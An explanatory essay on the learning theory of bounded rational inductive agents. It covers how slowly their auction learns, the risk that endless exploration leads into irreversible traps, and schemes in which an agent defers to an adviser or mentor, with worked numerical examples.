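In the Prisoner's Dilemma a BRIA must average at least 1/3 in the long run, but no theorem gives a round by which it must reach that average. An agent could choose at random for the first trillion rounds and still be a BRIA if it behaved properly afterwards, because both conditions concern limits, which no finite stretch of rounds can affect. The criterion also allows disasters along the way and does not account for the effect of a choice on later rounds.

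### How long a good hypothesis can wait

The auction shows how slow a BRIA can be. Suppose other hypotheses hold the agent's estimate at 0.5, and the tenth hypothesis on the list has found an option that pays 0.9. It starts with no money, so it can't outbid 0.5 until its allowance adds up to more than that. With the allowance $1/(n\,i^2)$, this takes until

$$\frac1{100}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)>\frac12 .$$

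The sum in brackets has to pass 50, but it grows only like the logarithm of $n$. This takes about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds, or 92,000 years at a billion rounds per second.

Oesterheld and colleagues give this allowance only as an example. An allowance of $1/(i^2\sqrt n)$ also meets their two conditions, and it adds up much faster:

| Place on the list | Rounds until it can outbid 0.5, with $1/(n\,i^2)$ | With $1/(i^2\sqrt n)$ |
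| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 51 | 9 |
| 5 | 151,000 | 49 |
| 10 | $3\times10^{21}$ | 660 |
| 100 | $10^{2171}$ | 6.3 million |

After its first win, the tenth hypothesis can cover its bids, because it pays about 0.5 and gets back 0.9. But the faster allowance lets the agent overestimate more. The bound on its average overestimation after $T$ rounds is about $3.3/\sqrt T$, which is 0.0033 after a million rounds, compared with 0.000024 for the slower allowance.

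So the astronomical wait comes from one choice of allowance. But both agents are BRIAs, so knowing that an agent is a BRIA gives us no information about its speed, whereas a regret bound does. With 100 procedures and two options, Exp4's bound falls below 0.1 per round after about 6,400 rounds, whatever the rewards are. In the auction, the hundredth hypothesis makes its first serious bid only after 6.3 million rounds, even with the faster allowance.

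This comparison puts the auction at a slight disadvantage, because the auction has to accommodate infinitely many hypotheses. A designer with only 100 could give each a starting wealth of 1. A hypothesis that never falls short of its promises could then always bid in full, so the agent's estimate would never be lower than that hypothesis's promise. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the money it hands out, which is 100 at the start plus at most about 24 in allowance over a million rounds. Its total reward would therefore be at most about 124 less than the hypothesis promised, or about 0.00012 per round.

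This finite-time guarantee follows from the accounting in Oesterheld and colleagues' proof, though they don't state it. It covers only hypotheses whose promised rewards are always delivered. A hypothesis that is right on average can lose its money in an unlucky streak and then has to wait for its allowance again. Exp4's bound doesn't have this limitation, but it requires the agent to randomise privately and measures the agent against a fixed table of rewards.

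### Mistakes that can't be undone

A BRIA can lose at most 1 in any single round, but its choices may affect which options it has later. Suppose each round offers a safe option with reward 0.8 and a lever with reward 0 that makes every later option worthless. The hypothesis "pull the lever and promise 1" keeps outpromising the agent, so a BRIA that covers it must pull the lever at some point. It can still meet the criterion afterwards, because no hypothesis can then keep a promise above 0. A faster allowance only makes the agent pull the lever sooner. If this is the tenth hypothesis and the agent's estimate is 0.8, the auction reaches it after about 1,660 rounds instead of $3\times10^{34}$.

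*Musings on Exploration* argues against agents that use logical induction and never stop exploring, because endless exploration "guarantees catastrophe" if the world contains irreversible traps. Its examples of acts not worth exploring include launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a similar result for agents that are guaranteed, in any computable environment, eventually to do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because for any course of action it gave up on, there is a possible world in which one more try brings the highest reward for ever. If each try carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent has about a 0.004% chance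 of surviving 1,000 tries. With probability 1 it eventually destroys itself or becomes incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way of earning nearly the maximum for ever. A BRIA is similarly exempt if it always estimates 1 and earns it, because it then has nothing to test.

An agent in a trap still counts as optimal by this standard, because no agent could do better from there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that to meet it, the agent even has to explore every trap, in case one of them leads to high reward.

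Regret minimisers are no safer. With ten options and a million rounds, the usual setting of Exp3 picks each option about 370 times through uniform exploration alone. Ordinary regret also does not measure the damage, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains. Once the agent has pulled the lever, every alternative earns 0 too, so its regret stops growing.

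Policy regret would count the loss, but Arora and colleagues found that no learner can always keep policy regret low. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with two possible worlds that no learner can tell apart before it acts. The worlds differ only in which of two actions leads to a state where the reward is 0 for ever.

A Bayesian agent can at least decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 up to some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will always give 0. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, the agent becomes 99% sure that the action will always give 0.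 Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. A BRIA would have to keep testing "take the second action and promise 1" for ever. That loses little reward here, but it would be fatal if the second action were the lever.

### Whether a world contains traps

*Musings on Exploration* recommends exploring only when the agent expects the information to be worth the risk. It also suggests that most real traps leave clues elsewhere. For example, small nuclear tests show how dangerous it would be to detonate a whole arsenal.

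Kosoy replied in the comments that whether a world contains traps depends on how we divide up our uncertainty. Suppose option A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while option B leads to each with probability 50%. If we treat this as a single world with chancy outcomes, A is the better choice, and an agent that takes it has no regret. We could instead divide it into many worlds, each with fixed results for A and B. In some of these (15% if the two results are independent), A leads to hell and B to heaven, so A is a trap there, although the odds and the best choice haven't changed. Kosoy concludes that we can only aim for an agent whose choices are best given what we believe, and can't expect to build one that almost certainly copes with every trap.

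This works well for a Bayesian agent, whose prior already averages over all these worlds. For regret learners, it means a designer can create or remove traps by changing the list of worlds in which regret must be low. It helps a BRIA less, because a BRIA has no prior to average with and must test the hypothesis about the lever however bad the odds are. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls traps a big open question for both theories in its title.

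### Asking an adviser

Kosoy's own proposal lets the agent hand a decision to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might have taken that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't yet discarded, and otherwise it delegates. If the agent cares about roughly the next $H$ rounds, its regret is of order $H^{3/4}$ and it delegates about $H^{1/4}$ times. Ignoring the constants, which grow with the number of hypotheses, a million rounds would give a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations.

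Cohen and colleagues' agent defers to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from it. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, and their agent asks for help in situations unlike those it has seen. Its regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. These bounds require the mentor's behaviour to be learnable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show that, in general, a learner either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

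Kosoy proves regret bounds, as do Plaut and colleagues, so regret learners can use this solution directly. A BRIA can't get the same protection by adding "ask the adviser" to its options, because it would still have to test the hypothesis that recommends the lever. The adviser would have to remove the lever from the options before the agent chose. Cohen and colleagues prefer this kind of pruning when the adviser can recognise dangerous acts, but they doubt that people always can. The only reason a person never carries out some dangerous series of acts may be that it is complicated and unfamiliar, and that person may not see the danger when a machine begins it.

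### Planning across rounds

A BRIA also misses ordinary gains that take more than one round. Suppose that in every odd round it can take 0.6 or 0.5, and that taking the 0.5 makes the only option in the next round worth 1 instead of 0.2. An agent that always takes the 0.5 averages 0.75 per round, while one that always takes the 0.6 averages 0.4. The hypothesis "take the 0.6 and promise 0.6" always earns what it promises, so the BRIA takes the 0.6 in nearly every odd round. It still satisfies the criterion, even though it passes up almost half of what it could earn.

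To plan, the agent would need hypotheses that promise rewards over several rounds. In the example, a hypothesis that invests could promise 1.5 for two rounds, against 0.8 for one that doesn't. Here the second round has only one option, but usually another hypothesis might win that round and waste the investment. Oesterheld and colleagues mention in a footnote, without developing the idea, that combinatorial auctions could optimise across decisions. These auctions allow bids for packages, so a hypothesis could buy the right to decide both rounds. The agent would need to know in advance which decisions were coming, or at least which rounds to sell together, and each test would last as long as the package. On AXRP, Oesterheld suggests that hypotheses could instead promise a discounted total, which avoids packages but requires each hypothesis to predict what its successors will do.

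Late rewards also make it harder to catch a hypothesis that promises rewards that never come. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a Bayesian agent that receives a message in Morse code, telling it to keep taking a costly action until a certain round, after which a long run of rewards will follow. When the round comes without the rewards, a new message apologises and promises even more. With an unfortunate prior, the agent obeys for a substantial part of its life, even though none of the worlds it considers contains a trap. In an auction, a hypothesis that trusted these messages would lose money on each failed promise, but only after the promised round had passed.

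### What a learning guarantee should promise

Demski and Kosoy debated this in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). They agreed that decision theory can't be separated from learning. Kosoy argued that an agent in Newcomb's problem must somehow have learned that the predictor is reliable, so one should study the repeated version of the problem.

They disagreed about a weak predictor that learns from the agent's past choices. The simplest such predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. With the payoffs that Bell and colleagues use, always one-boxing then earns 10 per round and always two-boxing earns 5, but an agent that has just one-boxed can get 15 in the next round by two-boxing. If each round counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, one-boxing is best when $\delta$ is at least 1/2. A BRIA, for which $\delta$ is effectively zero, two-boxes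 in nearly every round and earns 5.

Kosoy thought that an impatient agent should two-box, because it prefers a gain now to a larger one later. Demski thought that something besides impatience was going wrong. The two-boxer can regret not being an agent that predictably one-boxes. The one-boxer might earn more even in the first round if the predictor could study the agent's source code beforehand. Demski wanted a definition of regret that would count this loss.

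Kosoy also preferred a different kind of limit. The BRIA criterion lets time run to infinity, whereas Kosoy's limit makes the agent more patient, with $\delta$ approaching 1. An agent that mostly cares about the next few thousand years gains little from doing well in a million years' time. Under Kosoy's standard, the agent's loss over the whole period it cares about must become negligible, so slow learning counts against it. The standard also has drawbacks. A patient agent has more to lose from a trap, and Kosoy says that no single algorithm can work for every $\delta$ in the setting with an adviser.

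They also discussed problems in which the agent does best by committing before it learns something, as in Garrabrant's problem with the coin. Kosoy suggested letting the agent make commitments, so that it can learn from experience how predictors respond to them. Demski worried that the agent would commit to something stupid before it knew enough. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after a finite time, but wasn't convinced that every sophisticated agent must be able to solve such problems. Demski hoped for a solution without an arbitrary cut-off, and suspected that researchers should first find the right notion of regret, then judge schemes for making commitments by whether they help the agent keep that regret low.

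A BRIA could learn to make such a commitment if a single round covered both the commitment and its result. In Garrabrant's problem, suppose that before the coin lands, the agent can choose an option that binds it to take the 10 on heads and the 5 on tails, and that the predictor can see this choice. That option is a lottery worth 57.5 on average, so by the theorem on lotteries the BRIA would eventually earn at least that much on average.
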